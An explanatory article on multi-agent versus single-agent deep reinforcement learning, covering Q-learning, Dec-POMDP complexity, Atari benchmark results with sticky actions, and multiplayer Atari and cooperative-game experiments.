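# Is the gap between single-agent and multi-agent deep reinforcement learning due to algorithms or to benchmarks?

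## One learner, several learners, and how to tell where the fault lies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network, so that it can respond sensibly to situations it has not met in exactly the same form. The method became famous in the 2010s, when a simple network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*).

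Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learners into one environment, for instance as players on a team or robots in a warehouse. In their survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) say it is challenging to extend single-agent successes to settings with many agents. The difficulty could come from the learning algorithms, which may cope badly with other learners. It could come from the benchmarks, the games and simulated tasks researchers use to compare algorithms, if these misrepresent what the algorithms can do. Or the problem may be harder for any algorithm, and researchers may not agree on what solving it would mean.

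### How a single learner works

The usual model for one agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. In an Atari game, the actions are joystick movements and the reward is the change in score. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the software that presents Atari games to learning programs in this form, allows 18 discrete actions. If the agent sees only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the agent may have to remember what it saw earlier.

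A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, such as one full game. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay.

To act for the long run, an agent needs an estimate of what a situation is worth. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, one of the best-known algorithms in the field, keeps a table of these numbers and corrects one entry after every step. If the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, the correction is

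Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket holds the difference between a better-informed estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent takes on board. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward 1, the best next value 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, the difference is 3.5, and the entry rises from 2 to 2.35.

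According to Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this table provably reaches the right values if the numbers of states and actions are finite, every state-action pair is visited infinitely often, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The algorithm is also meant for a single agent that observes the full state of an environment whose rules do not change.

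An Atari game can show too many different screens for a table to store Q-values for all of them. The deep Q-network, or DQN, instead uses a neural network that takes recent screen images and outputs one Q-value per action. Two additions keep training stable. DQN stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive frames are too similar to make good training data. It also computes the "better-informed estimate" from an older copy of the network, refreshed only occasionally, so that the target does not shift with every update.

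Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. One network, the actor, outputs a probability for each action. Another, the critic, estimates the value of the current state. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate and lowers the probability of the others. Since one oversized update can ruin a good policy, PPO keeps each new policy close to the one that gathered the data.

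### What changes with several learners

When several agents act at once, the outcome depends on their joint action, the combination of their individual actions. To add support for several players to the Atari software, Black, Terry and Santos (2020), in *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, had to rewrite the function that advances the game so that it accepts a list of actions and returns a list of rewards, with one of each per player. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. One player has 18 actions, two have 18 × 18 = 324 joint actions, three have 5,832 and four have more than 100,000.

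The standard formal model of a team with a shared reward is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by its parts:

- a set of agents, and a set of actions for each;
- a set of states, with probabilities for the starting state;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each joint action;
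- one reward function for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations;
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor.

At every step, each agent chooses an action using only its own history of actions and observations. The environment then moves to its next state, each agent receives a new private observation, and the team receives a single reward. A solution is a joint policy, with a separate rule for each agent. With only one agent, the model is a POMDP.

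The size of the joint action space is one difficulty of this setting. The others are easiest to see in a small example. Two robots meet in a narrow corridor, and each keeps to its own left or its own right. If they choose the same side, they pass and the team gets a reward of 1. Otherwise they collide and the team gets 0.

If robot B keeps left eight times in ten, robot A will find that keeping left is worth 0.8. If B, still exploring, drops to three times in ten, the same action is worth 0.3, although the corridor hasn't changed. This is non-stationarity, meaning that an agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires a fixed environment, so it no longer applies, and Amato describes it as an open question when Q-learning converges with several learners, and to what. Non-stationarity also makes DQN's replay buffer unreliable,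 because the buffer fills with experience of partners that have since changed their behavior.

The shared reward also creates the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which agent's action earned the team's reward. When the two robots collide, both receive zero, and neither can tell from that reward which of them should have moved differently. With ten robots, one that did nothing useful receives the same reward as the one that did the work. This makes learning noisier. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report a formal result that the probability of a policy-gradient update pointing in the correct direction falls exponentially as the number of agents increases.

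Information is also split among the agents. A lone agent in a POMDP has to guess the hidden part of the world, and a team member also has to guess what its partners have seen, since their next actions depend on it. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that an optimal agent would in principle keep a running belief about the state and the other agents' policies or histories, but that computing this belief exactly is typically infeasible. Practical methods approximate it with networks that have memory.

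Finally, there may be several equally good joint plans, such as "both keep left" and "both keep right." If each robot has correctly learned that either side can earn 1 and breaks the tie by tossing its own coin, they collide half the time. Amato points out that even agents with perfect individual Q-values can fail, because those values do not show which actions belong to the same plan. An early remedy, distributed Q-learning, has each agent keep the action that last raised its value estimate. Since the team shares its reward, the agents' choices then come from the same successful attempt. This is guaranteed to work only when every agent sees the whole state and the same joint action always has the same result.

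Algorithms face these difficulties to different degrees, depending on what each agent knows and when. In independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. This works with any single-agent method and keeps each agent's action set small, but it does not address the non-stationarity. At the other extreme, one controller collects all observations and picks the joint action. This turns the team back into a single agent and removes most of these difficulties, but it requires constant communication and a choice among 324 joint actions. The controller can reduce this to 18 + 18 = 36 options by picking actions one agent at a time, taking into account those already picked, but every agent must still know what the others have chosen.

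Most current work uses centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), a compromise in which agents may use everyone's information while learning but act only on their own observations afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that CTDE is a design principle rather than a single algorithm. QMIX, for example, follows it by combining the agents' separate action values into one team value during training. In actor-critic methods, the extra information naturally goes to the critic because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the critic isn't used at execution. PPO has two multi-agent versions, IPPO, in which each agent estimates value from its own view, and MAPPO, in which it uses shared information. Many implementations also use parameter sharing, where all agents use one neural network, usually with an input that identifies the acting agent. This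 blurs the line between "independent" and "centralised" methods, because agents that share a network also pool their experience.

### Two tests

Suppose a team of agents does badly on some game, or suspiciously well. Two kinds of experiment help to locate the reason.

One way to tell whether the algorithm or the benchmark is at fault is to keep the task and change the algorithm. If a new algorithm scores far higher on the same game, the game was solvable and the old algorithm was at fault. If a plain method such as independent learning matches an elaborate one, the elaborate method's extra machinery is unnecessary on that game, though it may still help on games that need it. If every algorithm fails, the result is hard to interpret, because the algorithms may share a weakness or the highest achievable score may be lower than anyone assumed. These conclusions all depend on a fair comparison.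 A new algorithm often comes with a larger network, longer training and more careful tuning, and any of these, rather than the new idea, can produce the improvement.

A second test keeps the algorithm and changes the task. Researchers hide a teammate's position, randomise the starting positions, or split control of one robot between several agents, then train the same algorithm again. If the score falls sharply, the algorithm cannot handle the changed feature, and its earlier high score was no evidence that it could. If the score holds, that feature was not an obstacle. Changing several features at once makes the result hard to interpret. A game with more players, for example, often also has longer episodes and rarer rewards, which would make learning harder for a single agent too.

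In a small example of changing the task but not the algorithm, Tessera and colleagues trained MAPPO on tasks from the Multi-Particle Environments, in which simulated dots move about a plane. In one task, two agents each see the other's goal and can send each other rich messages all the time. In another, a speaker that cannot move sees the goal and has to guide a listener through a channel of three symbols. The listener's actions depended much more on its partner's earlier actions than the agents' actions did in the first task, and adding memory to the network helped more. How much coordination the algorithm learned therefore depended on what the task let the agents see.

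A benchmark can mislead by being too easy. If the opponents always start in the same places and do the same things, a team can win by memorising a sequence of moves, and its score will look like evidence of teamwork. A benchmark can also measure something other than what it is meant to measure. Agents scored only with the partners they trained with may have learned habits that fail with anyone else, while the benchmark's designers read the score as skill at cooperation. Tessera and colleagues warn that high returns can hide a failure to learn the coordination a task was meant to demand. An easy benchmark can also hide weak algorithms, because when every algorithm gets nearly full marks, nobody has a reason to look for their weaknesses.

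### Whether the problem itself is harder

Both tests assume that a better algorithm or a better benchmark would fix the problem. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with their size, gives a reason to doubt this. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which in theory counts as efficient. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. NEXP is larger still and contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, but may take longer to find one.

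In 2002 Bernstein, Givan and colleagues placed team problems on this scale in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. They considered planning, in which the solver has the complete rules of the problem, and asked whether some policy reaches at least a given expected return within a fixed number of steps that is smaller than the number of states.

| Model | Who acts, and on what | Complexity |
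|---|---|---|
| MDP | One agent that sees the state | P-complete |
| POMDP | One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents, each with its own partial view | NEXP-complete |

"Complete" means that a problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no polynomial-time method can solve every Dec-POMDP. If NEXP also contains problems that can't be solved in exponential time, as most researchers believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time. The result holds for two or more agents, even when their combined observations would reveal the state completely. The hardness therefore comes from dividing the information among the agents, and no part of the state has to be hidden from them as a group.

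The proof shows why. It starts from the puzzle of deciding whether a board can be covered with given types of tile, subject to rules about which tiles may touch. A short description can specify an enormous board, and the puzzle is known to be NEXP-complete. Bernstein and colleagues turned it into a team task in which the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent chooses a tile for its square. The team loses reward if the two choices break the rules. A single agent that saw both squares would only need to choose two tiles that fit together, but two agents that cannot see each other's square can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed in advance on a legal tiling of the whole board.

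Amato shows the growth by counting policies. With two actions, two possible observations and three steps, an agent has 7 possible histories and so 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, which makes 16,384 pairs for a team of two. With five steps, there are 31 histories, about two billion policies for each agent and more than four billion billion pairs. Some methods are more efficient than enumeration, but the worst case is still bad.

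For a particular game, much less follows. The theorem concerns a whole family of problems as their size grows, and it guarantees only that some members are terrible. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified classes of team problem that range from NEXP all the way down to P, depending for instance on whether one agent's actions affect another's part of the world. If every agent sees the full state, the team can compute one central plan and each agent can carry out its own part. The theorem is also about optimal play, whereas a benchmark asks for a good score. (Settling for a near-optimal policy offers no general way out, since the worst case of that problem is just as hard.)

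The complexity classes also don't closely match how hard tasks are in practice. MDPs count as "easy" because solving time grows polynomially with the number of states, but a video game has an astronomical number of states. Even single-agent POMDPs are undecidable with an unlimited horizon, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, yet researchers still train agents on partially observable tasks. The complexity results do rule out an efficient method that closes the gap on every possible team task. Whether any of this hardness applies to a particular game depends above all on whether the agents' private information matters for playing it well. Tessera and colleagues also distinguish worst-case hardness from the practical difficulty of specific benchmarks.

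### Whether researchers agree on the goal

An older objection questions whether there is one gap to explain. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007), argued that the field was pursuing five goals at once without saying which. Some researchers used learning to compute the solution of a game. Others wanted to describe how people or animals learn around each other, or to find out which learning rules are in equilibrium, so that nobody gains by switching to another. The other two goals were practical ones, to work out how the members of a team should learn and how one agent should learn to earn a high reward among others with their own interests.

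Shoham and colleagues use a small repeated game between two players to argue against simply importing single-agent methods. The row player chooses Up or Down, and the column player chooses Left or Right. The payoffs, row player's first, are 1 and 0 for Up-Left, 3 and 2 for Up-Right, 2 and 1 for Down-Left, and 4 and 0 for Down-Right. Whatever the column player does, Down gives the row player more. But if the row player keeps playing Down, the column player will settle on Left, and the row player gets 2. If the row player keeps playing Up, the worse move in every round, the column player will learn to play Right, and the row player gets 3. By adapting, each player also teaches the other, so learning and teaching cannot be separated. Shoham and colleagues concluded that there is "no a priori reason" to expect techniques that worked for one agent to prove relevant for several.

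This matters most where agents' interests diverge. For teams, Shoham and colleagues proposed weighing the value that the joint policy achieves against the computation, communication and learning time it needs. They also reported that extensions of Q-learning had done well in repeated games where all players share one payoff, but less well in general games with mixed interests. A low score for a cooperative team is therefore a meaningful failure, and the two tests above can be applied to it. Stone's (2007) reply in the same journal, *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, praised the article's account of the open issues but reversed its title.

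The measure of success for teams assumes that one designer builds and trains every agent. This fits the agents Shoham and colleagues described, which have "no freedom to deviate from the prescribed algorithm", but not a robot that must work with an unfamiliar agent or a person. A researcher who wants that kind of cooperation and one who wants the best possible trained team could see the same algorithm get the same score on the same game and reasonably disagree about whether it succeeded.

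## Atari games with one learner and with several

Researchers have struggled to extend deep reinforcement learning's single-agent successes on Atari games to teams. A few groups have also put two or more learners into Atari games, so there is evidence from the same console for both the single-agent and multi-agent settings.

### The benchmark and its records

The Atari 2600 is a home games console from 1977, with 128 bytes of working memory and more than 500 games. *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, runs these games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The group wanted to test general ability, so they looked for tasks that were varied and interesting enough to resemble practical problems. The tasks also had to come from outside the group, because researchers who design their own tests can easily favor their own algorithms without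 meaning to. The group tuned its methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from a list of 123 that had a single-player mode and met other criteria.

The first learning agents in "The Arcade Learning Environment" used linear models instead of neural networks. On 40 of 55 games, these agents beat crude baselines such as holding down one button. In Tennis and Double Dunk, doing nothing was the best policy, because an agent that does not play never loses a point.

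In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tested DQN on seven games. The network received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and trained on 10 million frames of each game. In training, the group cut every gain in points to +1 and every loss to −1 so that one learning rate would suit all the games. They used the same network and settings for every game, except that in Space Invaders the agent acted on every third frame instead of every fourth because the blinking lasers were otherwise invisible to it. DQN beat the earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three: Pong (20 points against −3), Breakout (168 against 31) and Enduro (470 against 368). On Seaquest it scored 1,705 points against the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues thought the games where DQN did poorly were harder because they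 require strategies that span long periods.

In 2015 DeepMind published results for 49 games in *Nature*. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN beat previous machine learning methods on 43 of them and reached over 75% of a professional player's level on more than half of the 49. Every game still needed its own training run. Plaat notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well, so the learning method carried over between games but the skill did not.

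The percentages come from a formula that puts different games on one scale:

human-normalised score = (agent − random player) / (human − random player)

Scores are scaled so that random play counts as 0% and the human reference as 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference values. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the human 14.6, so a score of 20 comes to 40.7 / 35.3, or 115%. In Breakout, the values are 1.7 and 30.5, so a score of 168 comes to 577%. Pong ends at 21 points, so no agent can exceed 118% there, and an average over many games depends heavily on the few with high ceilings. The percentage also depends on which human is the reference. Against the expert in the 2013 paper, who scored −3, the same 20 points in Pong would count as 232%.

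Some games resisted for years. By 2020 the leading agents, MuZero and R2D2, beat the human reference on 51 and 52 of the standard 57 games and often learned nothing at all on the others. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, traced these failures to two difficulties. In games such as Montezuma's Revenge an agent may need hundreds of actions to earn its first reward, so ordinary trial and error gives it nothing to learn from. In Skiing the reward arrives only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, and the agent has to connect a late penalty with an early mistake. (This is credit assignment over time. With one agent there is no credit to divide among teammates.)

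Badia and colleagues' agent, Agent57, learns 32 policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. At the start of every episode, a controller picks one of the policies, favoring those that have recently earned high returns, so the agent can explore heavily in one game and plan far ahead in another. No single setting would have worked for all the games. When the researchers raised R2D2's discount factor to 0.9999, R2D2 beat the human reference on Skiing but became very unstable across the full set. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the reference on all 57 games. It passed 51 of them within 5 billion frames and the last, Skiing, after 78 billion.

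On Atari, researchers kept the games and changed the algorithm, and the remaining failures disappeared. Part of the improvement came from more training. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calculates that Agent57's 100 billion frames equal 52.7 years of continuous play. But Badia and colleagues, testing on ten hard games, found that they needed all of their changes to match the human reference on every game. Later agents also needed far less training. MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), scored about 862,000 on Asterix after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had reached 763,000 after 90 billion. On Alien, though, Agent57's long training still gave it a score six times higher than MEME's.

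Fan argues that the usual human reference makes the algorithms look better than they are. Agent57 averages 4,766% of that reference over the 57 games, but Fan puts its average at only 126% of human world records.

In 2025 and 2026 researchers still used Atari heavily, though mostly for narrower questions. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, acknowledges that many consider the benchmark "saturated" but argues that it remains useful for understanding how agents learn. *JAXtari* (2026) calls it the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning and rebuilds the games so that researchers can edit them and run them on graphics chips. One active line of work limits how much experience an agent gets. The Atari 100k test allows 400,000 frames, about two hours of human play (*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World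 Models*, 2026). *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110.4% of the human reference under that limit with one model for all 26 games, which the original DQN could not have done. Other work still targets difficult games, such as *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), which compares agents on ten of them with 200 million frames each.

Researchers also use the games to test vision-language models, which take in both images and text. *AtariBench* (2026) gives each model 30 seconds of play and restarts the game if it ends early, because scores from full games depended too much on how the prompt's wording affected how often the model took risks.

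### What the single-player test contains

All of these results involve one learner. The opposing paddle in Pong and the rival snake in Surround run on fixed code. They may respond to the agent, but they never learn from it, so to the agent they are part of the environment. Q-learning's guarantees assume this kind of setting. The agent also sees the whole screen, and the last few frames show which way things are moving, so little that matters is hidden. Many games award points often, and those that don't, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, were among the last that Agent57 mastered.

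In these games, the same sequence of actions also almost always led to the same result, because the original console had no source of random numbers and each game starts in the same state under the emulator. An agent can exploit this by finding a good sequence and replaying it. Such a policy is open-loop, meaning that its actions depend on the time step and not on what the agent observes.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) uses an algorithm called the Brute to show how well a program can score by exploiting the lack of randomness in the games. The Brute builds a tree of every history it has tried, and one visit to a branch is enough to learn its exact value. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best sequence so far, follows it, and occasionally tries a random action in case that leads to a better one. In a 2015 comparison,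 it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games, so a high score on the benchmark did not require general competence.

Machado and colleagues addressed this with sticky actions. At every time step, the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. The agent can't predict these repeats, so a memorised sequence of actions soon stops matching the state of the game, while an agent that watches the screen can correct itself. They trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on the five original tuning games, with and without sticky actions.

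| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic version, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost 62% of its score on Beam Rider and more than 85% on each of the other four games, while DQN's scores barely changed. A linear learning method lost a little on each game but stayed far ahead of the Brute. DQN had therefore been reacting to the screen on these five games rather than replaying memorised button presses. Scores from the deterministic version alone could not distinguish between the two.

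To stop agents from relying on memorised action sequences, many researchers had begun each test game with a random number of idle steps. The game was still deterministic after that, brute-force methods still did well, and in Freeway the idle steps had no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones breaks up memorised sequences, but it can also make a competent agent jump off the pyramid in Q\*bert and lose a life. Under sticky actions, the agent can let go of the joystick before it reaches the edge and will probably stop in time. Open-loop policies later exposed a similar weakness in a StarCraft benchmark for teams.

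### Two independent learners in Pong

Few of the games in the original software have a two-player mode, and its interface accepted only one player. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modified the DQN code to send two sets of actions to the emulator and collect two rewards. They gave each paddle in Pong its own DQN, using the same network and settings as the *Nature* paper. In this simple form of independent learning, both agents saw the whole screen and neither had access to the other's network.

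The experiment kept the game and the algorithm fixed and changed only what the players earned when the ball went out of play.

| Reward scheme | Player who scores | Player who misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully competitive | +1 | −1 |
| Fully cooperative | −1 | −1 |
| In between | ρ | −1 |

The number ρ (rho) ranges from +1 to −1. At +1 the game is ordinary Pong, where one player's gain is the other's loss. At −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so their best strategy is to keep it in play.

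Tampuu and colleagues trained each pair for 12.5 million time steps, then ran ten games per pair and read the number of bounces from the game's memory.

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Time steps before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

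Competitive agents served quickly and bounced the ball off the walls at awkward angles, while cooperative agents hit it straight across. In some rallies both paddles moved to the top edge of the field and passed the ball back and forth along a horizontal line. At the edge, a random exploratory move can push a paddle in only one direction, and the agent can undo it on the next step. These rallies could go on indefinitely, which is why the averages in the last two rows are so large and so unstable, with standard deviations of 535 hits at ρ = −0.75 and 543 at ρ = −1.

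When scoring brings no gain, a player who serves can only lose points, so agents with ρ at or below zero learned not to serve, much as the earlier agents had learned not to play Tennis. During testing, one action in 100 was random, and one in four of those was the serve. An agent that never chose to serve would therefore serve by accident about once in 400 steps, which is close to the serving times Tampuu and colleagues measured.

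Two independent DQNs thus learned both to compete and to cooperate from raw images, even though each agent's learning made the other's environment non-stationary. They needed little coordination, however. Each agent could see the ball and both paddles, so neither had to guess what the other knew. They also did not need to agree on a plan beforehand, because an agent that returns every ball will do well with almost any partner that does the same, and it can tell from the ball's path where to go. The two robots in the corridor faced a harder coordination problem in a far simpler environment, because they had to choose the same side without a signal.

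The results also suggest that the algorithm may have held the agents back. Two equally good competitive players should each expect a reward of about zero, but both networks usually predicted about +0.5. Q-learning has a known tendency to overestimate. Tampuu and colleagues suspected that more accurate estimates would lead to clear cooperation at higher values of ρ, but they did not test a corrected version of Q-learning or any algorithm designed for several agents.

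Their choice of game affects what the success can prove. They required a real-time two-player mode, which excluded games like Breakout where players take turns. They wanted a naturally competitive game that a simple change of reward could make cooperative. They also required that DQN already play the game above human level alone, which excluded Wizard of Wor, a two-player shooting game, because DQN could not navigate its maze.

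The rule is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a second learner, because if DQN can't play a game alone, its failure with a partner can't be attributed to the partner. But the rule also means that the one game they tested, Pong, was one DQN could already play well alone. The Pong result shows that DQN can work with a second learner, but not how often adding one makes it fail.

### Eighteen cartridges for several players

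Five years later, Black and colleagues made the sample much wider by adding multiplayer support for 18 cartridges. Counting alternate modes that play like separate games, this gave 24 games. Fourteen of the cartridges came from the 19 candidates already in the Atari software, and four were new, including Joust and Warlords. The team left out Freeway and Blackjack because the two players in those games do not affect each other.

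| Type | Games | What the players face |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Boxing, Combat, Ice Hockey, Double Dunk, Tennis, Space War, two-player Video Olympics | Fast contests that one side wins and the other loses |
| Mixed-interest survival | Joust, Mario Bros, Wizard of Wor, Space Invaders | Waves of computer-controlled enemies, with rewards for fighting them and chances to harm the other player |
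| Racing | Flag Capture, Maze Craze, competitive Entombed | Mostly a contest with the maze or map |
| Long-term strategy | Video Checkers, Othello | Board games in which each turn takes many joystick moves |
| Free-for-all | Warlords | Four players, with temporary alliances possible |
| Two against two | Team modes of Video Olympics | Cooperation within a team and competition between teams |
| Cooperative | Cooperative mode of Entombed | Two players who share the reward for surviving in a maze |

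For research on teams with one shared reward, the list is thin. Only cooperative Entombed fits that description without an opposing team.

As a baseline, Black and colleagues trained Ape-X DQN, a version of DQN in which many copies of the game feed one replay buffer. They used self-play, training the agent against copies of itself, with parameter sharing. They then compared the reward the trained agent earned against a player that pressed buttons at random with the reward one random player earned against another. They chose a random opponent to see whether the trained agent could handle a player it had not met in training.

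In Boxing the agent learned to back away from punches and to push its opponent against the wall. In Tennis it learned to walk to the best spot for receiving a basic serve and stay there, which is enough to beat a random player but would probably not challenge a good one. A high score against a random player is therefore weak evidence of skill. The low scores are more informative. In Joust and Wizard of Wor the trained agent did significantly worse than the random player it replaced.

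Black and colleagues suggest that the mixture of interests in these two games is a likely cause. Each player can earn points by fighting computer-controlled enemies, alone or with the other player, or by attacking the other player. If training concentrates on that threat, both copies of the agent may settle into cautious play and collect few points. They propose training against a varied league of opponents, as DeepMind did for the strategy game StarCraft II.

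The explanation is plausible, but mixed interests can't be sufficient, because Space Invaders and Mario Bros also have them and Black and colleagues report no such collapse there. It fits better to say that the collapse occurs where a player scores directly by destroying the other, which is possible only in Joust and Wizard of Wor among the four games. In Space Invaders a player gets points when the aliens destroy the other player, and in Mario Bros a player can only steal the other's rewards.

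The low scores may also reflect the choice of test partner. Caution makes sense against a copy of oneself that has learned to attack, but it wastes time against a harmless player who moves at random. The agents may therefore have learned to play, but with a policy fitted to their training partner. In Wizard of Wor, some of the trouble could also come from the maze, which was why Tampuu and colleagues had avoided the game. If the maze were to blame, the same algorithm would also do badly in the single-player mode. If the attacks were to blame, scores would recover once players stopped earning points for them. Black and colleagues ran neither experiment and used only one learning algorithm, so their results show that self-play with DQN goes wrong in two games, but not why.

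### Team games played from images

Research on cooperative agents has mostly given them compact lists of numbers, such as positions and health, instead of pictures. As part of a larger study, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) ran eleven multi-agent algorithms on image-based games in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Two of these games are directly relevant to Atari. One is cooperative Entombed, the Atari game that Black and colleagues had studied. The other, Cooperative Pong, resembles the experiment of Tampuu and colleagues but comes from PettingZoo, a software library of multi-agent tasks, rather than from an Atari cartridge. Each agent sees only its own half of the screen, and the right-hand paddle has a stepped shape that makes its returns harder to control.

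Papadopoulos and colleagues trained every algorithm for 5 million time steps, with five separate runs. To save computation, they processed the images with a frozen copy of ResNet18, an existing image-recognition network, instead of training that part of the network. They did not tune the algorithms for these games after preliminary trials had shown no significant differences, and used settings from the original papers or the defaults of their software library.

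| Algorithm | Basis | Cooperative Pong | Cooperative Entombed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAT-DEC | Actor-critic with a transformer | 200.0 | 10.0 |
| QMIX | Q-values | 199.6 | 8.0 |
| QPLEX | Q-values | 197.8 | 8.0 |
| CDS | Q-values | 197.1 | 11.1 |
| EMC | Q-values | 196.5 | 8.0 |
| MASER | Q-values | 104.3 | 8.0 |
| HAPPO | Actor-critic | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| MAPPO | Actor-critic | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| COMA | Actor-critic | 1.1 | 7.7 |
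| MAA2C | Actor-critic | −0.3 | 6.6 |
| EOI | Actor-critic | −1.6 | 6.5 |

In Cooperative Pong, scores on the same task varied widely between algorithms. Five algorithms came close to 200, so the game can be solved from these images in 5 million steps, and the frozen image network kept enough information to play well. MAPPO's low score of about 13 was therefore due to the algorithm as it was run in this experiment.

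It is less clear whether MAPPO fell behind because of a weakness in coordination. Most of the successful algorithms learn Q-values from a replay buffer, so they can train on each step many times. MAPPO and most of its relatives learn only from recent play, which puts them at a disadvantage when training steps are limited. Tampuu and colleagues had given their agents two and a half times as many steps. MAPPO might have caught up with more training or with settings chosen for the game. But learning from recent play doesn't fully explain the results, because MAT-DEC also learns this way and scored a steady 200 in all its runs.

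None of the eleven was an independent Q-learner like the pair in the 2015 experiment, so we can't tell from QMIX's score whether its way of combining the agents' values into a team value helped here. A plain DQN with a replay buffer for each paddle might have done as well. That comparison would be especially interesting in a game where each player sees only half the field, since the two DQNs in Atari Pong saw all of it.

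Entombed showed the opposite pattern. Scores ranged only from 6.5 to 11.1, and Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that no algorithm had found an effective policy. Two players must move down through a constantly changing maze that is only partly visible. Dead ends are common, and players escape them with a rare power-up that clears walls. Because power-ups appear on either side and break walls symmetrically, the players do best on opposite sides of the map.

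The scores are hard to interpret. Black and colleagues give both players a point for each section they pass and also when they restart a stage, which happens after they lose a life, so some of a team's reward can come from dying. QMIX, QPLEX, MASER and EMC all scored exactly 8.0 with no variation between runs, as one would expect if they had learned the same simple routine. When every algorithm fails like this, the cause could be the maze, the images, the short training, the odd reward, or the need for two players to divide the map between them.

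### Whether single-player Atari hides coordination or lacks it

The standard 57-game Atari test does not require coordination between learners. One learner controls the game and receives all the reward. Everything else on the screen follows fixed code, so there are no teammates whose learning changes the environment or whose private observations matter. An algorithm could beat the human reference on every game and still give a team no way to settle on one of two equally good joint plans. High Atari scores are therefore not evidence for or against an algorithm's ability to work in a team.

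Some Atari cartridges have two-player modes that the original software could not reach. Using them changes the difficulty by very different amounts, so the number of learners is a poor guide to how much coordination a game needs. In Freeway a second player adds no difficulty, because the players never interact. In Pong a second learner makes the environment non-stationary, but the problem stays manageable because the learners see the full screen. In Wizard of Wor players can gain by attacking each other, and in Entombed they have to divide up space.

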